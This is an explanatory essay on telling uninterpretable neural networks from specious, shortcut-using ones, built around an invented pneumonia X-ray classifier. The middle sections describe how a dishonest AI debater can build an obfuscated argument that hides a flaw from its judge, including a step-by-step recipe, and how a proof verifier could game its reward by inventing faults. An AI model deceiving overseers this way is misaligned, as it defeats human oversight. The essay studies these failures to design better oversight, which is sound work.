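# When a model cannot be explained: telling an uninterpretable model from a specious one

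## What does it mean to translate a model, and for the translation to fail?

A neural network is a program built from layers of connected units, and its behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The result can be a program that works well but that nobody can read. AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs and can tell Shih Tzus from Pomeranians, has over 60 million weights. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski says that understanding the network requires some understanding of all of them.

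Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to put a model's workings into human terms. Its tools sometimes fail, and then somebody has to decide what the failure means. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and adopts it after it gets 94 per cent of the scans held out from training right. A radiologist asks what in the scans the network's predictions depend on, but the tool meant to show this returns nothing she can use.

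The hospitals want a system that detects pneumonia on every ward and scanner where doctors will rely on it. This is the model's intended task, meaning what its makers or users want it to do across all the conditions in which they will rely on it. The developers measured its accuracy on the scans they set aside. Measurable checks like this, which people use to decide that a model does the intended task, are its surface criteria. A genuine model does the intended task, while a specious model meets the surface criteria without doing the task. Either kind could score 94 per cent on the scans the developers set aside.

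### Why a good score settles so little

Training looks for a function $f$ with a low average error on the distribution $P$ from which the examples come:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

For the X-ray classifier, $X$ is a scan, $Y$ the correct diagnosis and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The developers estimate $R_P$ on fresh scans from the same $P$. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many functions with about the same $R_P$, and nothing in the procedure selects the sound ones. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random steps in training), in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Held-out scores stayed about the same, but results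 on tests of other conditions varied.

Underspecification is a different problem from the usual one of biased data. If the training scans from one hospital show far more pneumonia than the rest, a network that recognises the hospital may outscore one that looks only at lungs. Under underspecification, a sound model scores as well as any other, but training may still return an unsound one.

In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Test pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all three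 work on them too. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position. Position was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and in test data with the same layout, but not in general.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". So whether a model is specious depends on what someone wants it to do. If the task had been to sort pictures by position, the same network would have been genuine. Passing one extra test under new conditions doesn't prove that a model is genuine either, because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail later.

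### The translators

A translator is any method that turns a model's internal states or behaviour into statements a person can read. Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, called her tool TCAV a "translator for humans" in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). A doctor collects perhaps twenty images that show a concept she cares about, and TCAV estimates how much that concept raises the network's probability of a given diagnosis. Kim works with concepts because, although anyone can already inspect the raw numbers, people do not think in pixel values.

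Feature attributions and probes are other ways to translate a model. Feature attributions divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. For an X-ray, the result is a heat map over the image. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the values its units take for a given input. If a probe can recover the patient's age from the activations, they contain that information, but the network may not use it.

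Dictionary methods train a second network to break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A person or a language model then labels each component based on the inputs that activate it most. Attribution graphs connect these components in a diagram that shows which ones influence which others in producing an output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which criticizes the field, describes it as the attempt to reverse-engineer a network down to its neurons and circuits.

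Two kinds of translation produce ordinary prose. Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, which a reader can take as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have also trained language models, such as natural language autoencoders, to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words.

A prose explanation of a model can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without being true of how the model produces its output. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (Jessica, 2021) relays a colleague's warning that explanations of opaque models can turn into "stories" that agree with most of the predictions but have no direct connection with what goes on inside. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* acknowledges that the same may be true of people, who may decide by one process and explain by another. The usual test for faithfulness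 is to intervene by changing an internal state or an input, then check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### What counts as a failed translation

Sometimes a translator gives no output. TCAV discards a concept if it affects the network no more than a random direction in the activations would, a result Kim describes as "I don't know." That description conflates correct null results with failures to translate. If the X-ray classifier doesn't use rib fractures, a null result for them is correct. The problem arises when every concept on the radiologist's list gives a null result.

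The output may also be incoherent, as when a heat map is speckled evenly over the whole scan, or when the examples that activate a component most strongly have nothing visible in common.

The easiest failure to miss is output that reads well but predicts nothing. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, took a neuron near the end of an image classifier and inferred two labels for it from the pictures that activated it strongly. Both labels looked reasonable, but when they were tested, the neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards". A confabulation is a fluent statement by a translator that is false of the model or its input. It does more harm than no output because nobody knows to look further.

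### Four causes

The radiologist's blank result could come from a genuine model that relies on an alien concept, one that nobody can effectively put into human terms. Conscious Entities' *Explaining to humans* (2019) holds that networks are likely to use methods that are sound and yet "in principle incomprehensible to human beings." This is a strong conjecture, and a weaker version requires only that the audience lack the concept today. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats explaining a network and interpreting it as separate questions, and argues that familiar accounts of scientific explanation already cover networks. On that view, a network can have an explanation that its audience cannot use.

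The radiologist could also find nothing when searching a specious model. The search is for opacities, fluid and collapsed tissue, the features that make an X-ray look like pneumonia, and a classifier that identifies which hospital took the scan contains none of them.

Translation can also fail because the translator is defective. Networks are hard to take apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports models that follow different procedures for variants of one task, for no apparent reason, and models with several independent groups of components that all do the same thing. Researchers have also switched off one part of a model and watched other parts take over its function. Intervening on such a part changes little in the output, so a tool that relies on interventions will wrongly drop the part from its account. Researchers measure how often a translator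 goes wrong by testing it on planted models, which they build or train so that they know the mechanism or hidden behaviour in advance.

Finally, the mechanism may have no short description in any vocabulary. An alien concept might be short to describe to an audience that already had it, but a mechanism made of a million small exceptions would take long to describe to anyone, even if each exception were readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test of transparency, which is whether a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By that test, a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though each line is in plain English.

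These causes can occur together. Someone may use a poor tool on a specious model, and length can be a problem for genuine and specious models alike. A model is uninterpretable if no available translator can translate its workings for a given human audience. When people contrast "uninterpretable" with "specious", they mean a genuine model of that kind. Whether a model does its task and whether anyone can translate it are separate questions, as four versions of the invented classifier show.

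| | Translatable | Not translatable |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | It responds to cloudy patches in the lung, and a heat map marks the patches. | It responds to a lung texture that accompanies pneumonia in every hospital and for which radiologists have no concept. |
| **Specious** | It reads the hospital's label in the corner of the scan, and a heat map marks the corner. | It recognises the hospital from faint scanner noise spread over the whole image, and no tool returns anything readable. |

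A specious model may be very easy to explain, as in the lower left cell, although people tend to treat an explanation as proof that a model is sound. In a study of pneumonia risk, a readable rule-based system had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the hospital sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. Nautilus quotes the researchers' inference that the neural networks trained for the same purpose had certainly learned it too. The same shortcut was therefore in both lower cells, but people could see it only in the rule-based system.

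The lower right cell also has real examples. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) describes image classifiers that make confident predictions from signals that look like nonsense to people but are valid within the dataset, so accuracy tests do not reveal them. The radiologist's classifier belongs somewhere in the right-hand column if her tool is sound, but it could belong in any of the four cells if the tool is defective.

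### Verification, validation and "meta"

Engineers distinguish two ways of checking a system. Verification asks whether it meets a stated specification, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. For neural networks verification has an exact form, which *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives as follows. Take a network $F$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $P$, and determine whether

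$$\forall z \in \mathcal{X},\; P(F,z)$$

holds. The property might be that the classifier's verdict on a certain scan stays the same however the brightness of the pixels shifts within one per cent. A proof covers every such altered scan at once. Testing cannot match that: as Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, put it, an engineer who has found *n* failures knows that there are at least *n*, when she would like to know that there are at most *n*. Verification is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, but the tools have improved a good deal in recent years.

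A classifier that reads the corner label could pass this kind of verification. The label stays legible when the brightness shifts by one per cent, so the classifier's verdict holds and the proof is correct, but the model is still specious. *VeriX* (2022) notes that a proof of this sort does not show why a network makes a prediction. Verification also cannot simply replace validation, because nobody knows how to write "this patient has pneumonia" as a property of pixels. The term "validation" can itself confuse, because in machine learning "validating" a model usually means measuring its score on held-out data, which checks a surface criterion.

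The checks so far examine the model. When the radiologist asks whether she can trust her heat-map tool, she is examining the method used to check the model. Meta-verification, in the broad sense, means examining whether we can trust such a method and what its failures mean. The term has no settled usage.

The practice of testing a measure of success seems to come from weather forecasting. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6 per cent were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert observed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 per cent. A forecaster who did that would be specious in the most obvious way. Gilbert proposed a measure that corrected for chance. Finley had 28 hits among the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast or seen. Gilbert subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both numbers,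 then divided the first by the second to get 0.216. He also tested the measure itself, working out its limits and what made it rise or fall. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) calls those tests an early form of "what might be referred to as 'metaverification'", the study of whether verification measures have the properties they should.

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, credit Murphy with the term and give a good example of what such study can establish. A score is proper if a forecaster does best by stating her true belief, and equitable if all constant, unskilled forecasts earn the same expected score. Let $S_1(p)$ be the loss for a forecast probability $p$ when the event happens and $S_0(p)$ the loss when it does not. Propriety requires the ratio of slopes $S_0'(p)/S_1'(p)$ to equal $-p/(1-p)$, which varies with the forecast.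 Equitability requires it to equal the constant $-\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the event's long-run frequency, so no score that averages separate losses for each forecast can satisfy both.

In AI the word usually refers to something narrower. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as a verifier that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The training reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's. That left a loophole: the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof with the right score and invented faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such analyses, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied its rating into the reward:

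$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would have been.

*CAPE* (2025) uses the word in much the same way and reports that invented faults fell from 19 to 4 per cent. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier compares a verifier's output with expert annotations, so it catches missed errors as well as invented ones. The "meta-verification step" in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) compares two systems that label historical documents, and a historian settles disagreements. Other papers describe such checks without using the word. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, uses the phrase "validating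 the verifier", and one of its measures is how a verifier behaves on candidates built to score highly without succeeding.

Most of this work starts with a verifier that has produced something to check. Shao and colleagues also needed a rule for when it finds nothing, so they count a proof as correct if repeated attempts find no fault that meta-verification confirms. They could defend this rule because they had checked the resulting labels against expert judgements and the two agreed well, but the radiologist has no such comparison for her heat-map tool.

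## Why can a failed translation not say which kind of model it met?

The radiologist expected a readable result from her heat-map tool because she was assuming several things at once. She took it that the model was genuine ($G$), that the translator worked ($T$), that she had the concepts she would need to follow the account ($C$), and that the account would be short enough to read ($L$). Together these assumptions imply a readable result $R$:

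$$(G \land T \land C \land L) \Rightarrow R$$

She got no readable result, and from that she can infer only that at least one assumption is false:

$$\neg R \Rightarrow (\neg G \lor \neg T \lor \neg C \lor \neg L)$$

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because physicists need other hypotheses to derive a prediction from it, and any of them could be responsible for a wrong prediction. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. For example, in the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the law, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some of them again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none, and this time the law was wrong. Nobody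 could have worked out from the discrepancy alone which assumption to drop.

$G$ belongs on the list only because the radiologist is searching for signs of pneumonia. If the translator could report any feature, she would expect a readable result from both genuine and specious models, so $G$ would drop out of the first formula. A failure would then give her no logical reason to suspect the model.

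Scientists usually deal with the problem by testing the other assumptions separately. The radiologist could try her tool on a test model that she knows relies on a planted corner label, or show the blank result to a physicist who knows more about scanner noise. Such checks rarely make an assumption certain, because a tool that finds a planted label may still miss a faint texture. So she needs a way to reason with assumptions that are only probable.

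### How far a failure should move her

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is specious ($S$) after a translator has failed on it ($F$):

$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid G)\,P(G)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 models that score well on held-out scans, 200 are specious and 800 are genuine. The translator fails on 80 per cent of the specious models, which is 160, and on 70 per cent of the genuine ones, which is 560. Specious models therefore account for 160 of the 720 failures, so a failed translation raises the probability that the radiologist's model is specious only from 0.20 to 0.22.

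How strongly a failed translation suggests a specious model depends on how much more often the translator fails on specious models than on genuine ones. If it failed on only 10 per cent of the genuine models, there would be 80 such failures beside the 160 on specious models, and a failure would raise the probability that the model is specious to 0.67.

| Translator fails on this share of genuine models | and this share of specious models | Probability of specious after a failure (before: 0.20) |
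|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

In the third row, a failure is evidence that the model is genuine. That could happen if most shortcuts were simple, like corner labels, and easy for a translator to pick up, while sound methods were subtle. The radiologist can't tell from her blank result which row she is in. She would need the translator's failure rates on both kinds of model, which researchers can estimate only on planted models.

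A different kind of test, such as trying her model on scans from new hospitals, can be much more informative. Suppose 95 per cent of genuine models pass this test but only 20 per cent of specious ones do. Of the 720 models on which the translator failed, 532 genuine and 32 specious ones would pass, so a pass lowers the probability that hers is specious from 0.22 to about 0.06. The other 28 genuine and 128 specious models would fail, so a failure raises that probability to about 0.82.

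This calculation assumes that, within each kind of model, the two results are independent, so untranslatable models pass the new test no more often than the others of that kind. That may well be false, because a shortcut that consists of faint scanner noise is hard to translate and also keeps working at any new hospital with the same make of scanner. If half of the 160 untranslatable specious models passed, instead of a fifth, an untranslatable model that passed would have a 0.13 probability of being specious, about twice the earlier figure.

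### A theorem about failed proofs

People who try to prove things about software face an exact form of this difficulty. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models write formal specifications, which are logical statements of what a correct program may output for a given input. One of their examples is a program that sorts the elements at every third position of a list and leaves the rest where they are. To test a specification, Yang and colleagues take an input with its correct output and ask a language model to prove that the specification accepts the pair. Rocq, a proof-checking program, then checks every step.

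If the specification does accept the pair, the language model finds a proof with some probability $p$, which depends on the difficulty of the proof and the skill of the model. If the specification rejects the pair, the probability is zero, because Rocq lets no false proof through. Hence

$$P(\text{no proof} \mid \text{accepts}) = 1 - p, \qquad P(\text{no proof} \mid \text{rejects}) = 1.$$

Yang and colleagues derive a theorem from this. Someone who sees a search fail, and has no other information about $p$, cannot tell whether a proof is hard to find or does not exist. If the model does find a proof, that settles the question.

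They also call a failed search "fundamentally uninformative" about the specification, which goes too far. The search fails more often when the specification is wrong, so a failure is always some evidence against it, and anyone who knows $p$ can calculate how much. If the prior probability that the specification is wrong is, say, 0.20, a failure raises it to 0.26 when $p$ is 0.3 and to 0.83 when $p$ is 0.95. The theorem applies to someone who doesn't know $p$, as the radiologist doesn't for her heat maps.

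The experiments in the same work show how low $p$ can be. The researchers wrote specifications for 164 programming exercises by hand and had experts review them, so most failures on these presumably came from the prover. They tried six language models as provers, all from 2025 or earlier; newer models may do better. The best one proved the first test case for 76 per cent of the specifications, but proved all of the several hundred test cases per exercise for only 30 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the specifications without executable recursive definitions, which changed their style but not the programs they described, and the same prover succeeded markedly less often.

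They could not avoid circularity entirely. A stronger prover gives a better assessment of a specification, but finding out which prover is stronger requires good specifications. They started by trusting the hand-written specifications, picked the prover that did best on them, and used it to judge machine-written ones. Testing a translator on planted models follows the same plan.

### Whether a readable account settles the matter

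A successful translation is less conclusive than a proof in Rocq, because translators have no equivalent of Rocq's checker. Some of the readable accounts they return are confabulations.

In the invented example, the translator returned readable accounts for 240 genuine models and 40 specious ones. Suppose that half of the 40 accounts name the shortcut and the other half describe signs of lung disease that the model does not use. A radiologist who reads an account describing lung disease then has one of 260 such accounts. Of these, 20, or 8 per cent, belong to specious models, whereas with proofs the corresponding share is zero.

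She can lower that share by intervening, but even a faithful account can show that a model is specious more easily than it can show that it isn't. If the heat map marks the corner label, and covering the label reverses the diagnosis on scan after scan, she can be close to certain that the model is specious. If the map marks a cloudy patch and covering the patch reverses the diagnosis, she has learned that the model used the lung on that scan, but it may still use the label on another. To show that the model isn't specious, she would need an account that is both faithful and complete across the conditions in which doctors will rely on the model, and computer scientists have reasons to think such accounts are hard to get for any network.

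### Questions that are hard to answer about any network

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computation it takes to explain a single decision by a classifier. They compared three families of classifiers that take a list of yes-or-no features and answer yes or no. Binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees. Perceptrons add up weighted features and check whether the total reaches a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are basic neural networks made of layers of such units.

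| Question about a verdict | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How few features are enough to guarantee it? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs that share certain features get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, like verification, but a proposed answer is quick to check. For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking an answer is hard. Confirming that ten features out of fifty guarantee a verdict may require considering every setting of the other forty, of which there are more than a trillion. The #P-complete problems involve counting, and most computer scientists believe they are even harder.

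The first question is easy for a perceptron, because you can rank the features by how strongly each supports the verdict and flip them from the top. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so ranking no longer works. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, and their table gives a reason for caution, since finding the smallest guarantee for a verdict is hard even in a decision tree, which most people would call readable.

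Those questions concern inputs, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability also ask about circuits, meaning subsets of a network's neurons together with the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when run alone, and a small sufficient circuit would be a good start on an explanation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of a given size is NP-hard.

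One of their proofs uses a classic puzzle: given a list of party guests and of who knows whom, are there $k$ guests who all know one another? They convert any such party into a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons exactly when $k$ guests all know one another. For ten guests that makes 57. Anyone with a fast way to find small circuits would therefore also have a fast way to solve the puzzle, and there is none unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of solution. Few computer scientists believe that. The result holds for every interpretability tool, including those that nobody has built yet, because it concerns the question and not the method.

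Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyzed many variants of the problem in a longer study, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder than finding one that matches on a single input, by the same step from NP to $\Sigma_2^p$ as in the table.

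That gap helps explain why some circuits look faithful when researchers test them on a dataset but prove unfaithful when the inputs change. Adolfi and colleagues point to a popular automated method that removes one component at a time as long as the output barely changes. Because the method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits. It is well suited to the easier task of finding a circuit that works for a given input and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. They prove that this task can be solved quickly. The rest of such a circuit may be unnecessary, and the circuit may not work for other inputs.

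These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to decompose, but the radiologist's may not be one of them. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although they read the experiments so far as evidence against this. Good general-purpose solvers can also often solve NP-complete problems in practice.

The difficulty of these problems depends on the network's size and wiring, not on what it is for. A network that detects pneumonia can be as hard to analyse as one that recognises hospitals. Insofar as translators fail because the computation is too large, they fail on both kinds of model at similar rates. The last row of the table of invented rates illustrates this case, in which a failure leaves the probability unchanged.

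### Arguments too large to check

Suppose the translator makes every step of a model understandable to the radiologist, but there are far too many steps for her to read. Researchers have studied a similar problem in AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. One breaks its case into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a step small enough for the judge to check. Researchers hoped the judge could trust a huge argument after following one path through it, because an honest opponent would always pick the subclaim that contained the flaw.

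In trials with human debaters and physics problems, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A recipe from formal logic shows how one works. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater chooses a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, so an opponent who can't tell whether $A$ is true can't identify the false one. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

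Suppose a judge checks ten of those assertions at random. All ten hold in a sound argument of the same length, and all ten hold about 99 per cent of the time in the obfuscated one. A clean spot check is therefore almost worthless as evidence because, like the radiologist's blank result, it is nearly as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

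Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors other than itself. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number $X$ and claims that there is no such factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this argument because it looks so unlike the honest one. They saw no such difference in their physics examples, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. They give worked examples but don't measure how often experts miss the flaw.

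Their diagnosis bears on alien concepts. An expert's real reason for an answer may be short because she has concepts that compress it and experience that leads her to trust them. An explanation for a layperson can't use those concepts, so it can be enormous. A genuine model whose concepts people lack is in the expert's position. Someone could in principle spell out its reasons in plain steps, but the judge still couldn't tell the result from an obfuscated argument.

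### A protocol that asks for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer the problem by changing what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims as before, but the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them and no longer has to find the false one.

The debate runs through rounds that count down from $k = d$ to $0$. Bob first states a probability for Alice's whole claim. In each round, with $\hat p_k$ as Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion, Alice bets that it is too high ($a_k = -1$), about right ($0$) or too low ($1$), and she lists the subclaims on which it rests. Bob gives his probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true ($v_k = 1$) or false ($v_k = 0$).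 Alice earns, and Bob loses,

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(v_k - \hat p_k),$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that sets how fast the stakes grow from round to round. Alice then chooses the subclaim to discuss next. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of the random draw. Alice also gets a payment at the start that is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Bob thus loses money only if his estimates are wrong in a direction that Alice can predict. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. The subclaim that Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same with that subclaim, the next error is about 0.01. Alice cannot profit from the flaw because she cannot find it either.

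Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. Against any Alice there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that he can shrink by computing more. So an Alice who earns close to the honest payoff must be right nearly all the time, and people can read this off her average score without following her arguments.

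The first guarantee requires that Alice can answer every subquestion her own breakdown raises, and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. It takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, and $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities. A version of July 2026 corrects this by bounding each subclaim's overall probability of error.

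When every one of an argument's $q$ subclaims must hold, $\rho$ equals $q$, its maximum. The honest payoff is then so small that Bob needs an extremely fine margin to tell honest from dishonest play. His computation grows with $1/\eta^2$ and exceeds what he would need to check every step of the full argument. The protocol therefore doesn't help with long arguments in which every step is essential, the kind that most worried Barnes and Christiano. Bob's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

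The guarantees cover only the correctness of answers, and the radiologist wants to know more than that about her model. A debater could give correct answers and still have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the example of an honest debater that leaks information through the transcript.

The second guarantee needs no stability. When Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many subclaims, whether or not the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments made via unstable decompositions", and they would rather reject a sound argument than let a false one through. A high score for Alice is therefore good evidence that her answers are right, but a low score may only mean that she had no stable way to explain them.

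## Can a model do its task in a way no human can understand?

The radiologist's blank result may mean that her model is sound but uses concepts she lacks. Some philosophers, writing about foreign languages and old scientific theories, doubted that we could ever have evidence of concepts we can't understand. If their argument also holds for neural networks, nobody could ever have good grounds for calling a model's concepts alien.

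### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that other cultures or earlier scientists might see the world through concepts entirely unlike ours. A set of concepts goes with a language, he reasoned, so people with wholly different concepts would speak a language we couldn't translate at all. But any evidence that we couldn't interpret their activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech, so we would have no way to tell that they were speaking.

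This rests on Davidson's view of how interpretation starts. Suppose a linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows, and hears a woman say the same word whenever it begins to rain. To learn what the word means, he needs to know what she believes, but he can't know that until he understands her words. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, by which the linguist assumes that her beliefs are mostly true. He can then infer that she probably believes it is raining, and that the word probably means that. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), the interpreter looks for a common cause of the speaker's utterance and his own response. An interpreter who succeeds will therefore find that the speaker largely agrees with him. If he fails completely, he has no grounds for ascribing any beliefs to the speaker, so he hasn't found a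 strange mind.

Davidson did allow for small failures of translation. One language may lack a word for a group of things that another language names, but people can describe the gap because they can translate nearly everything else.

Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) replies that people recognise codes before they break them, and scraps of dead languages before they can read them. Sankey also denies that understanding requires translation. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into, and a bilingual can understand a foreign expression that has no equivalent in her home language. Even if nobody could test for an untranslatable language, the idea could still make sense and such a language could still exist.

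Much of what people call untranslatable is also more limited than what Davidson argued against. No term in modern chemistry exactly translates "dephlogisticated air", although the eighteenth-century chemists who used the term were sometimes referring to oxygen. A historian can still explain it in ordinary English, and anyone willing to study the old theory can learn it.

### Success without translation

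Davidson's argument does not apply well to models, because people can measure a model's success without understanding the model. On Davidson's view, the linguist can tell whether the woman's sounds are speech only by interpreting them, but the radiologist can compare her model's verdicts with laboratory tests. She already understands the verdicts, so only the steps between scan and verdict would need interpreting.

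Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, gives the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition its predictions matched the measured shapes to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Nobody needed to interpret the network to establish this accuracy. Boge also quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction but hadn't directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

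Part of Davidson's point still holds. Failing to interpret a sound doesn't tell the linguist whether it is an alien language or noise, and failing to interpret a model doesn't tell the radiologist whether it is uninterpretable or specious. But she can also test the model in new hospitals, which doesn't require interpreting it.

Philosophers have recently begun to discuss the idea that a machine might have contents unlike human ones. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, distinguish alien content from alien metasemantics. Metasemantics concerns what makes a word or an internal state mean what it does. A human word plausibly gets its meaning from how speakers have used it, while the content of a network's internal state might depend on what training rewarded. Cappelen and Dever hold that AI's metasemantics will be alien to some extent. If they are right,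 an interpreter who applies human standards to a network may be looking at the wrong facts, and failing to find contents that way would be poor evidence that the network has none.

This work is at an early stage. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, a talk abstract, asks how anyone could recognise alien contents as contents, and calls much of its answer exploratory. Matti Eklund, responding to Cappelen and Dever, asks what AI systems' language might mean if they really use and understand language, and sets aside whether they do.

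### The Actually Smart Hans

Boge doubts that networks have concepts, even on an undemanding definition. He counts as a concept any fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others, and that helps explain what the owner can do. Alex, a parrot that psychologists trained to answer questions about colours and shapes, arguably had concepts in this sense, because he could say whether two objects he had never seen before matched in colour or in shape. Boge argues that networks have only functional concept proxies, parts that play the role of a concept in some tasks but fail in others in ways that show they are not concepts.

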